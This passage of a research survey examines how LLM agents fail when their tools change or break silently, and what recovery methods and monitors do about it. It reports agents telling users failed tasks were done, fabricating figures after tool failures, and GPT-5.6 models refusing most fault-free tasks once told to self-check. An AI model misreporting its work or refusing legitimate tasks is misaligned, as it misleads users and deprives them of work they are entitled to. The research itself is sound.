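Part of the decline may also come from how Liu and colleagues chose the tasks. They wrote them for the original servers and kept only those that looked solvable there, which would favour the originals over any altered version. A test on real servers fits this explanation: GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current versions and 6.63 with older ones. Liu and colleagues count this as further evidence that changes to servers hurt agents, but GPT-5.4 may have scored lower with the older versions because the tasks were written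 for the current ones.

### Retry loops after a tool disappears

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, tested what happens when tools disappear. Their program, ProEvolve, creates successive versions of a simulated online shop, first adding features, then adding shortcuts between existing functions, and finally removing some tools. The score is the share of a task's stages that the agent completes.

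After the removals, four of the five models scored lower than in the original shop. GPT-5 fell from 56% to 45%, while its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6. Li, Xie and colleagues attribute the extra calls to retry loops on tools that no longer worked. Claude Opus 4.5 made slightly fewer calls than before (4.4 instead of 4.7), but its score still fell from 49% to 37%.

The comparison with the original shop reflects both the removals and the earlier additions. All five models did worse after the removals than on the version just before them, and GPT-5 fell from 77% to 45%. Harder tasks may explain some of the declines, because ProEvolve generates new tasks for each version.

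Experience with earlier versions didn't reliably help. When Li, Xie and colleagues gave the agents records of past interactions, most models made fewer calls but completed no more of their tasks, and some completed less. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the full records but got worse with summaries. The researchers suspect the summaries made removed tools seem more widely available than they were.

### How training can make recovery harder

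The conventionally trained model on ToolQA-D kept calling old tools after error messages recommended new ones. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem even when the prompt described the new tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to do chores in a simulated house, using 13 tools with names such as `Go`. They then merged these into five. To walk to a counter, the model had to write `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")`. Any call in the wrong form returned only "Invalid tool format".

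The size of the drop depended on the harness, the software that decides what the model sees. Kim and colleagues used the same harness in training and testing:

| Information in the harness | Drop in success rate (points) | Calls in an invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| One-line tool descriptions | 47.8 | 81.2% |
| The same, plus a list of usable tools at each step | 45.2 | 75.1% |
| Full descriptions, usable tools and the object being carried | 17.3 | 4.3% |

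With one-line descriptions, the model wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which matched neither the old tools nor the new ones. With full descriptions, it nearly always used the right format, but about a third of its correctly formatted calls weren't possible at that point in the task. It still succeeded in 69.6% of tasks, down from 86.9% before the change.

When trained with a different algorithm, the model with one-line descriptions succeeded in only 2.7% of tasks after the change, compared with 13.5% for the same model without this training. Just renaming the tools, for instance from `Go` to `NavigateTo`, was much less disruptive. The results suggest that training on one fixed set of tools can make a model worse at using a reorganised set, and that a list of available tools isn't enough to prevent this. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small models trained for narrow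 work, like the ones they tested.

### Comparing the tests

These experiments differ in whether the model could see the change and in what a failed call returned:

| Study | Documentation in the prompt | What a failed call returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Old | The replacement with an example, or a vague refusal |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | New | A list of the faults in the call |
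| Liu and colleagues | New | The server's ordinary errors |
| Kim and colleagues | New | "Invalid tool format" |

Only Chen and colleagues tested an unannounced change, and the most important error messages in their test named the replacement. SchemaShield-Lite's improvement of 22.5 points doesn't show how well it would handle an unannounced change. If the validator had only the old schema, it would approve an outdated call and could reject a correct new one.

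None of the four studies combines outdated documentation with errors that report only that a call failed. Canedo and Chethan's test with the least helpful message comes closest, because the models had to satisfy rules they couldn't see, but those rules hadn't changed. The models succeeded in 10% to 20% of attempts on the recipe service. To learn how well agents recover from a change with so little help, researchers could run ToolQA-D with current models and replace its deprecation messages with "Request failed".

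## Detecting changes that produce no error

Recovery methods such as ToolEVO and SchemaShield-Lite start only when something rejects a call. After a silent change, nothing rejects the call, so the agent has to recognise from the result that something is wrong, or other software has to check the result.

### Kinds of silent change

The hotel's developers could change their tools in at least five ways without causing an error:

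| Kind of change | What the developers change | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| New unit | Prices switch from euros to dollars | `"price": 120` |
| New default | A booking that doesn't mention breakfast now includes it | `{"accepted": true}` |
| Shortened list | A search that used to return all 80 free rooms stops at 50 | 50 real rooms |
| Stale data | The search reads a copy of the database that is a day old | Rooms that were free yesterday |
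| New meaning | `03/04/2027` changes from 3 April to 4 March | `{"accepted": true}` |

Real services behave in similar ways. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* gives the example of Microsoft's Azure MCP server, where leaving out one setting enabled public network access in one test release and disabled it in the next. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked 14 public research APIs for more records per page than they allow. Six returned a shorter list without an error.

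A renamed parameter can also cause a silent failure if the service ignores names it doesn't recognise. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 research APIs, and ten ignored at least one of them. These services returned the count for the unfiltered search, which was up to 691 times too large. The researchers were testing callers' mistakes, not changes over time, but an agent that kept using an old filter name after a rename would get the same kind of unfiltered count if the service ignored that name.

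### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Tools Fail*, how models treat wrong results from a tool. They wrote 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and put a broken calculator's answer in the prompt. The answer had a wrong digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. Five models from the GPT, Command-R and Gemini families often copied it and made up a justification. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

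A short warning that the calculator could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 86% to 89%. These models are now very old, and a calculator is unusually easy to check because a model can do the arithmetic itself, while it has no comparable way to work out how many rooms a hotel has free.

### How often agents notice

In October 2026, Kraishan tested agents on longer tasks, including managing files, booking travel and trading shares. Six models attempted 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. In most trials, software introduced one fault, which was a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a corrupted result. To corrupt a result, the software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Another model read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as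 a problem.

Agents detected 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of plausible wrong values, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly. These false alarms make the detection rates less useful than they look, because a reported problem may not be real.

Suppose 5% of all results are silently wrong. Out of 1,000 results, 50 would be wrong, and at these rates an agent would flag 29 of them. It would also flag about 255 of the 950 correct results:

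```
P(wrong | flagged) = (0.05 · 0.588) / (0.05 · 0.588 + 0.95 · 0.268) ≈ 0.10
```

Only about 10% of the flagged results would be wrong, and the agent would miss 21 of the 50 wrong results. Half of the flagged results would be wrong only if about 31% of all results were wrong. An agent's suspicion may therefore justify one more quick call, but it is too weak a reason to rewrite the tool's documentation.

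Reasoning models recovered from faults at about the same rate as ordinary models from the same families. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often.

Kraishan's study doesn't measure how agents adapt to a lasting change, because each fault occurred once and later calls worked normally. An agent could often succeed by repeating the call. Corruption changed the value the agent saw but not the underlying state. If `book_room` started reading dates month first, by contrast, repeating the call would repeat the mistake, and the room would actually be booked for the wrong date.

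Li and colleagues tested failures that do persist, using live commercial services such as the people search that accepts `vp` but not `vice_president`. In September 2026, the models they tested detected silent failures in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases the models told the user that no matching records existed, and in another 12% they invented a figure. The tasks differ too much to compare these results directly with Kraishan's 58.8%, but an empty list is probably harder to question than a corrupted number because it is a believable answer.

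### Asking the model to check

To try to improve detection, Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the model to check, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. For two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, this changed detection by 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, both within the range of chance. Detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

That finding comes from one prompt and one model family, but Dip and colleagues got a similar result with seven open models. Their agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, while the server silently ignored a condition or miscounted in some other way. Agents reported a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs. A checklist for inspecting results lowered this only to 72.3%.

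The warning in Sun and colleagues' study may have worked better because a model can tell that 9 × 27 isn't 2,043. In the catalogue tasks, the agent received a single plausible number, and reading it more carefully couldn't reveal that the server had ignored a condition.

### Answers built on incomplete data

An agent that misses a fault may confidently give the user a false answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced nine kinds of fault into 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They tested four agents, which used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 2,100 runs with a fault, 17.3% ended in a wrong or unsupported answer presented as fact. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned incomplete data and 15.3% when it denied permission.

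Partial data also led to more false answers in an experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, who kept the fault at the same point in the task and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, but the agent had correctly added up the rows it received. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think it is making anything up, which helps explain why an instruction never to make up values didn't help in such cases. The instruction lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with incomplete data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

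*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise found that the rate of fabrication depended almost entirely on whether the response was marked as a failure. After a tool failed, agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. None of the nine prompts audited from production agent frameworks included instructions for handling tool failures.

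Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes silent failures in a personal assistant that ran continuously for months. In one case, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news, and the language model turned it into an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks, with silent periods of 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while its thousands of automated tests caught almost none. These figures come from one system and exclude failures that nobody noticed.

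### Calls that change meaning while they wait

A correct tool call can become wrong before it runs if the operator replaces the server while the agent waits for a person's approval. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* describes a test of this with GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. The model left the recipient out of its call because, under the definition it had read, the call would go to a safe default. While the call waited for approval, the researchers changed the default to a protected recipient and sent the usual notification that the tool list had changed. The agent's software left the call unchanged, and all 12 calls held this way went to the protected recipient.

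Agents can avoid some of these failures by setting important arguments explicitly instead of relying on defaults. When a call to GitHub's server included `private: true`, both the old and new versions treated the repository as private. But explicit arguments don't help if the meaning of a value changes, as with the date `03/04/2027`.

The researchers also built a gateway that records which version of a server each call was written for. A newer or older version can run the call only if an analysis of its source code shows that the effect stays within what was approved. In a test with six waiting calls, the gateway ran the three that would still create private repositories and blocked the three that would have made them public. Requiring the original version blocked all six, while approving the other version for every call ran all six and made three repositories public. The gateway's main drawback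 is that someone has to review how each server's code works, which outsiders usually can't do for a hosted service.

### Code repairs that pass their tests

Changes to programming languages and libraries can be silent too. After an upgrade from Python 3.9 to 3.12, for example, a program may print `3` where it used to print `Priority.HIGH`. If a language model repairs the program, developers will probably test the repair before using it. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong repairs pass such tests. Their 73 tasks covered 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the SQLite database. For each task, they made a set of possible repairs, ran every one and used hidden tests to check which were correct.

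A check on typical inputs passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release note, reduced this to 6.5%, and the check still blocked only 1.0% of correct repairs. GPT-5.6-luna chose inputs about as well as the researchers did. It was given the release note but not the program, and its inputs, up to three per task, reduced the share of wrong repairs that passed to 7.0%.

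These percentages depend on which wrong repairs are among the options. When models wrote whole programs instead, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were harder to catch.

After an unannounced change to a hosted tool, an agent has no release note to help it choose which inputs to test. It also can't get the expected output by running the old version, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues did. But someone can save some of the tool's correct outputs in advance.

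### Known-answer calls

A known-answer call is one whose correct result someone has saved. Software repeats the call on a schedule and compares each new result with the saved one. Suppose the hotel has a booking for 3 April, and `list_bookings` currently finds it with the date `03/04/2027`. If the tool starts reading dates month first, the booking will disappear from the result. A booking for 5 May would not reveal the change, because its date reads the same in either order.

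The number of calls needed depends on how quickly the operator must learn of a change. An hourly check of 100 tools takes 2,400 calls a day, and an agent could still use a changed tool for almost an hour before the check detects it. The method suits tools that only read data, because repeating a `book_room` call every hour would create 24 unwanted bookings a day unless the software also cancelled them.

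Known-answer calls can raise false alarms when the data changes but the tool doesn't. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the same query returned 3,216,043 records and then, two calls later, 3,216,042. To handle this, they sent the basic query twice and allowed for the difference. An old booking that nobody will edit is a better choice for a known-answer call than a count of free rooms.

The method also misses any behaviour that the saved calls don't use. No one seems to have directly measured how much scheduled known-answer calls help agents, but the code-repair study suggests that typical calls alone would miss many changes. Wu's experience also suggests this. A review of 15 incidents found that the assistant's automated rules had prevented none of them, although rules added afterwards blocked 87% from recurring.

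### Relations between outputs

Software can sometimes detect a wrong answer without knowing the right one, because several answers have to agree. For example, rooms in Paris with breakfast and rooms in Paris without breakfast should add up to all the rooms in Paris:

```
with breakfast + without breakfast = all rooms in Paris
      30       +        70         =        100       filter works
     100       +       100         ≠        100       filter ignored
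```

Dip and colleagues built this check into SilentGuard, software that runs an agent's tool calls. After a filtered count, SilentGuard sends the extra queries itself. If the numbers don't add up, it tries once more and then withholds the count from the agent. The table compares this with only warning the agent, on the catalogue tasks with silent faults. It gives the percentage of runs in November 2026 that ended in a wrong answer.

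| Response to a failed check | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warn the agent | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Withhold the count | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Most models that received a warning still gave the wrong number, so detecting a fault doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. When Dip and colleagues told the GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves, the models gave wrong answers only 4.5% of the time on average. But their accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most of them.

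SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Under silent faults, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. SilentGuard makes no extra model calls, but each filtered count needs at least two more queries.

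The check misses errors that are consistent with each other. If prices switch from euros to dollars or the search uses yesterday's data, the counts still add up. When Dip and colleagues tested the software on six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

A simpler check can be enough if the provider publishes an accurate list of parameters. On nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, but rejecting names not on the provider's list reduced them to 21.0%. Without such a list, software can change a filter's value and see whether the returned count changes. This caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names.

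### A second source

Comparing a result with another source can expose changes that leave a tool's outputs consistent with each other. If a hotel's tool gives a price of 120 and a travel site lists the same room at €105, the tool may have switched from euros to dollars. This check requires at least one more call and perhaps another subscription, and the comparison fails if both sources get their data from the same place. When the sources disagree, the agent must still work out which one is right.

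After a call that changes something, the agent can use another tool from the same service to read back what was stored. Xu and colleagues tested this on agents that had learned an earlier version of a calendar, task-list or mail tool. In 347 of the 348 runs where these agents failed despite having complete documentation, they told the user that the task was done. Telling the agents to read back the stored result and correct any mistakes raised their success rate from 46% to 91%. When the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, the same instruction raised it from 23% to 69%.

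This instruction probably worked better than Kraishan's because it made the agent get new evidence instead of looking again at the same result. It also required more model calls. Agents averaged 6.5 calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 for agents whose knowledge was current.

A service can save some of these calls by returning the stored record after every change. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this raised success from 45% to 79% with 4.6 model calls per task. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake but didn't correct it.

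Reading back works only if the record shows the meaning of what the tool stored. Xu and colleagues' tools returned words such as "Tuesday" and "Highest". If the hotel's tool returned `03/04/2027` for a booking on 4 March, the agent would see the same text it had entered and find nothing wrong.

### A separate monitor

Software can also check tool results for the agent. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a monitor that learns rules from 400 successful tasks, much as Daikon learns conditions from a running program. A rule might be that a price is always positive or that an order's status is one of a few words. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds a warning and a list of other tools the agent could try.

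*When Tools Fail* (2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that includes both temporary and permanent silent faults. In August 2026, a monitor that gives models warnings and a list of alternative tools raised the share of ToolMaze tasks completed by four DeepSeek and Qwen models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The list seems to have mattered most. In a separate test, warnings alone gave no improvement, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points.

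The monitor added 7% to the cost of running the agents. Having another language model review each call before it ran added 498% and helped less. The monitor also has a much lower false-alarm rate than agents checking their own results, so its warnings are more useful when faults are rare:

| Detector | Faults flagged | Correct results flagged | Flags that are right if 5% of results are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
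| Agents in Kraishan's study | 58.8% | 26.8% | 10% |
| Model judge with Dip and colleagues' extra queries | 82.4% | 13.9% | 24% |
| Outcome Monitors on ToolMaze | 79.6% | 1.39% | 75% |

The three tests used different faults, and the judge's rates are per run instead of per result, so the last column is only a rough guide. The monitor did worse on faults modelled on Wu's production incidents, flagging about 46% of them. It caught 83% of faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 22% of those inside plausible text. Its warnings didn't raise the completion rate on these tasks.

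Kaynar and colleagues' monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to supervise the agent after an error, and code to check whether the values in the final answer came from the tools. It cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%, but supervision alone required 6.4 extra model calls per run. With incomplete data, it cut false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Supervision began only after an error, and a total calculated from half a table would pass the code check because it matches the rows that the tool returned.

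A monitor that examines only the returned result is nearly useless when that result looks normal. On Dip and colleagues' catalogue tasks, Outcome Monitors flagged 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. Blocking the flagged answers still left 70.9% of the faulty runs with a wrong answer. A language-model judge did no better until it received the results of the extra queries. Blocking the answers it flagged then reduced wrong answers from 70.8% to 6.1%.

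## Keeping tool knowledge across tasks and versions

Once an agent has worked out that `book_room` reads dates month first, it can save the rule so that later tasks don't need the same trial calls. But an agent with a saved rule is less likely to check the tool again, so the rule can do harm if the hotel later changes the date order.

### Four places to keep a lesson

| Place | How a lesson gets there | How it returns to the model | How to correct it | How to delete it |
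|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training on examples | Always present | More training | No simple way |
| Rewritten documentation | An editor such as ToolObserver revises the description | With the tool's definition | Edit the description | Restore the original text |
| Notes | The agent writes them during or after a task | The software loads the whole file or searches it | Edit or replace the note | Remove the note |
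| Skill library | A model turns successful runs into procedures | The software searches for skills that suit the task | Revise and retest the procedure | Retire the skill |

A stored lesson helps only if the model sees it at the right moment. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps one file of lessons per tool and adds a summary of that file to the tool's description, so the model sees the lessons whenever it considers calling the tool. Searching a large collection of notes is less reliable. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated note can remain highly relevant to the task, so the search still returns it. The agent may also ignore a correct note. In one test in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the search found the latest correct value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

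Notes can also get worse as a model revises them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) warns that repeated summarizing tends to drop rare but important details. In a test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model that could rewrite its notes scored 6.8 points lower than when it could only add notes, and 20.8 points lower than when it could add and delete notes but not edit them. Replacing a wrong note therefore seems safer than repeatedly revising it.

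### Adding tools to the weights

Wang and colleagues, who developed simulated trial and error, tested how much a model forgets when it learns new tools by fine-tuning. They split their 50 APIs at random into four batches and trained a Llama model on one batch after another. They then repeated the experiment with replay, which means mixing old examples into each new round of training. The replayed examples were 10% of those for each earlier API. The table shows the percentage of correct calls on the first batch of tools:

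| Latest batch learned | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

After the last round, the model made 34.7% of calls correctly across all 50 APIs without replay and 72.8% with it. Training on all the tools at once gave 74.1%, so replay prevented nearly all the overall loss. But accuracy on the first batch still fell by about five points per round, and four rounds are too few to show whether that decline would level off.

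Replay preserves whatever the old examples contain. If `book_room` had switched from day-first to month-first dates, examples from before the switch would teach the model the old order again, so someone would have to remove them before replay. Wang and colleagues leave open how to make a model unlearn an outdated tool.

Keeping lessons outside the weights doesn't entirely prevent forgetting. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents that keep revising their own skills can gradually stop using earlier ones when their tasks change.

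### Notes in ScrambleToolBench

Toh and colleagues tested whether keeping notes helps agents in their terminal, where tool names are scrambled. Each agent kept its notes in two tables, one listing what each tool seemed to do, its parameters and how confident the agent was, and the other holding step-by-step recipes for tasks. The agent saw both tables before every action and could update them as it acted.

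Four models attempted the tasks with and without notes. When some names moved to different tools between tasks, notes raised the mean completion rate from 60% to 74% of episodes. When the tasks also had random failures and time windows, notes raised the rate from 11% to 20%. This was a gain of seven episodes out of 80, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for six of them. Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed no episodes in this second setting, with or without notes.

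Toh and colleagues conclude that notes work well only if the agent regularly prunes them, because outdated entries otherwise persist. Their evidence for this is thin. When tool names changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names more often with notes than without them (2.76 vs. 2.38 calls per task), but it also completed more episodes (60% vs. 35%). For Qwen and Gemini 3.5 Flash, notes cut calls to outdated names by about half.

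The pruning example is a single episode in which Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that names had moved and decided to clear its tool table. Toh and colleagues didn't compare agents that pruned their notes with agents that didn't. Clearing the whole table seems wasteful, since each reassignment moves only 7 of the 28 names. It would also destroy the record of old names that cycle tracing needs. An agent could instead mark the entries it doubts and keep the rest.

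### Old notes and version labels

Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that outdated knowledge does harm. When the documentation for their calendar, task-list and mail tools was incomplete, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with current experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%.

Xu and colleagues also varied where the experience was stored, using tasks that agents could rarely do without it. When the earlier task was still in the conversation, success was 53 percentage points lower with outdated experience than with current experience. The gap was 20 to 30 points when the experience was in a memory file, retrieved notes or a skill. Agents with notes consulted the documentation more often, which may explain the smaller gap.

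More practice made the problem worse. The success rate with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. In one run, the model detected that a field was missing from the current definition but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

An update may therefore hurt a long-standing user more than a new one. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the same API change affects two people. An agent with no stored skills may recover after one failed call, while one with old notes and reporting skills may start failing at several unrelated tasks.

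In Xu and colleagues' tests, recording the service's version in the memory file reduced the loss only from 27 points to 20, while putting the current documentation next to the file reduced it to 10. A version label can show that a note may be out of date, but the agent still has to find out what changed. *STALE* (2026) found that models can fail to apply new information even when they identify the outdated memory.

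Software can instead record what each note depends on and withdraw the note when that changes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether, a system that does this for agents that publish software and data. Suppose an agent has confirmed that a library passes its security checks, and the library relies on a signing key. If someone later revokes the key, the announcement names only the key, and the agent's note still lists the library as safe. Tether stores the exact versions each result depends on and withdraws the result if any of them fails or a newer version appears.

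In simulated histories, agents with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because of a dependency, while agents with Tether published 0.3%. Discarding every stored result after any failure was as safe as using Tether but required 32% more checks. Tether works only if it captures the dependencies. When conversations mentioned dependencies separately from the results, the share of unsafe items published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

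A system can withdraw a note without deleting it. The one in *Verifiable Memory* (2026) keeps the previous version of each entry it updates. This would also be useful for notes about tools, since an operator may restore an older version of a tool.

### Δτ-Bench: six versions of a large tool set

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents can keep up with hundreds of changing tools. The benchmark has 1,588 tasks in 42 simulated domains, such as booking artists and monitoring livestock, and reserves 397 of them for testing. Its tool set goes through six successive versions of 799 to 892 tools each. From one version to the next, some tools get new names or parameters, some split into several tools, and others merge into one. An old tool may disappear or remain available next to its replacement. Some descriptions are incomplete or out of date, but every task can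 still be completed.

The best system, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, completed 42.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% without Codex, so the software around the model made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 41.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 30.0%. Finding the right tools was a major difficulty. Codex's searches found 90% of the tools it needed, but only 20% of the results were relevant.

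These scores may be slightly too high. An agent passes if its changes to the database include all the required ones, and the test doesn't penalize extra changes. An agent could make the right booking, cancel someone else's and still pass.

Qiao and colleagues also calculated the shortest sequence of calls that completes each task in each version. They use it to score efficiency:

```
task fails:     score = 0
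task succeeds:  score = min(shortest route / calls made, 1)
```

The *improvement discovery rate* is the average score on tasks whose shortest route has become shorter since the previous version. The *degradation adaptation rate* is the average score on tasks whose shortest route has become longer. Qiao and colleagues also calculate both rates using estimated costs instead of the number of calls.

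Suppose a five-night stay requires five calls to `book_room`, and the hotel adds a `book_stay` tool that can book all five nights in one call. An agent that still makes five calls completes the task but scores 0.2. If the hotel instead splits `book_room` into two tools, booking one night takes at least two calls instead of one. An agent that books the night in four calls scores 0.5.

These rates measure less than their names suggest. Neither includes what the agent did before the change, so an agent with no memory can do well on both. Renaming a tool also leaves the number of calls the same, so a task that breaks only because a tool was renamed counts towards neither call-based rate.

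### Skill-learning methods and STEWARD

Qiao and colleagues tested four existing methods that create skills from experience, using the older model DeepSeek-V3.2. All four did better than the same model without skills in the first version of the tool set, but AutoSkill completed fewer tasks than that model in the third and fifth versions. On tasks whose shortest routes grew longer in the third version, AutoSkill and EvoSkill both scored 0, while the model without skills scored 11.1%. That group may have been very small, since one perfect result in nine tasks would give the same percentage. SkillOpt completed the most tasks of the four, but it used about three million tokens per task to create and refine its skills, two to three times as many as the others.

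Qiao and colleagues then introduced STEWARD, in which a manager model maintains the tools and skills together. Its library has three levels. Planning skills outline whole tasks, atomic skills describe reusable operations, and tool skills explain how to call individual tools. Each atomic skill lists the tools it needs.

When the tool set changes, the manager first adds or revises skills using new successful runs on the training tasks. It then checks each atomic skill's list of required tools against the tools now available. If a required tool is missing, the manager deactivates the skill but keeps it in case the tool returns. During a task, it gives the agent relevant skills and the tools they require, and the agent can ask for more.

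STEWARD completed an average of 39.0% of tasks across the six versions, compared with 36.4% for SkillOpt. From the second version on, the other methods used 1.2 to 5.5 times as many tokens as STEWARD to maintain their skills.

STEWARD's availability check tests only whether a tool still exists. If the date order in `book_room` changed, the skill that uses the tool would stay active, and the manager could correct that skill only if new training runs revealed the problem. In Δτ-Bench, a program checks each of those runs against a known correct result, but a company that uses live services would have to write such tests itself.

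### When a tool splits in two

Suppose an agent's library contains this skill:

```
skill:  book_for_member
needs:  find_member, book_room
steps:  1. find_member(name)        → guests
        2. book_room(date, guests)
note:   date is MM/DD/YYYY
```

The hotel replaces `book_room` with two tools. `hold_room` reserves a room for one hour and returns a `hold_id`, and `confirm_hold` completes the booking. The skill now fails at step 2. An agent might treat `hold_room` as a renamed `book_room` and stop after receiving `{"accepted": true}`. The hotel would then release the room after an hour because the booking was never confirmed.

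A correct repair helps only once if the agent doesn't save it. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) point out in *SkillOps* that fixing a skill during one task can leave the defect in the library, where it will cause the next failure.

The agent's operator could handle the change in three ways:

- **Rebuild the library.** A model discards all the skills and writes new ones from fresh runs. It learns the two-step booking, but it also has to relearn how to use `find_member`, which hasn't changed, and test the date format again.
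- **Update the dependent skill.** The software finds every skill that lists `book_room`, and a model replaces step 2 with calls to `hold_room` and `confirm_hold`. It keeps the date rule as a guess to check and leaves unrelated skills alone.
- **Keep the old skill with a version label.** This costs almost nothing and would be useful if the hotel restored `book_room`. But every agent that reads the skill has to work out the split for itself.

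Qiao and colleagues compared the first two approaches with leaving the library unchanged, which is the closest they came to testing a version label. All three started with the same skills. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the tokens used for maintenance per task:

| Approach | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 | Maintenance tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 33.9 | 39.6 | 0 |
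| Rebuild | 34.6 | 39.0 | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| Update incrementally | 36.8 | 40.8 | 0.8 and 1.0 |

Updating worked best for both models and used fewer tokens than rebuilding, but the margins were small. With GPT-5.5, updating scored 1.2 points higher than doing nothing, a gain of about five of the 397 test tasks, and used about a million tokens per task.

Helping the agent find current tools seems to matter more than maintaining its skills. GPT-5.5 completed 39.6% of tasks with an unchanged library, compared with 31.7% without STEWARD. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.2, letting the agent search for more tools during a task raised success by 8.7 points, while letting it search only for more skills barely helped. But adding skill search to tool search raised the degradation adaptation rate by 11.4 points, so skills seem useful once the agent can find the tools they refer to.

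Song and colleagues' system maintains a skill library mostly by fixed rules, such as merging duplicate skills and retiring ones that keep failing. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports that this maintenance raised success on household tasks from 71.9% to 79.5%. The test compared the agent's planned actions with a reference sequence but didn't carry them out, so it can't show whether the repaired skills would work in practice.

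### When the old routine still works

A stored skill can also keep an agent from discovering a better tool. After the hotel adds `book_stay`, an agent with a skill for making five separate calls to `book_room` will still book the five nights. It gets no error, so a repair method that waits for failures never starts. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) describes the same problem with software releases, which can make a skill outdated without producing an error log.

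Psychologists call similar behaviour in people the Einstellung effect. Someone who has solved several problems with one method tends to keep using it even when a simpler one is available. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which chess experts kept looking at a familiar solution while they reported searching for a better one. Xu and colleagues note that agents behave similarly but don't claim that the cause is the same.

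An agent may find a better option and still not use it. In most trials in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), agents ignored solutions available in their environment, even with high reasoning effort and explicit instructions to investigate. Giving them a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to follow up on what they found.

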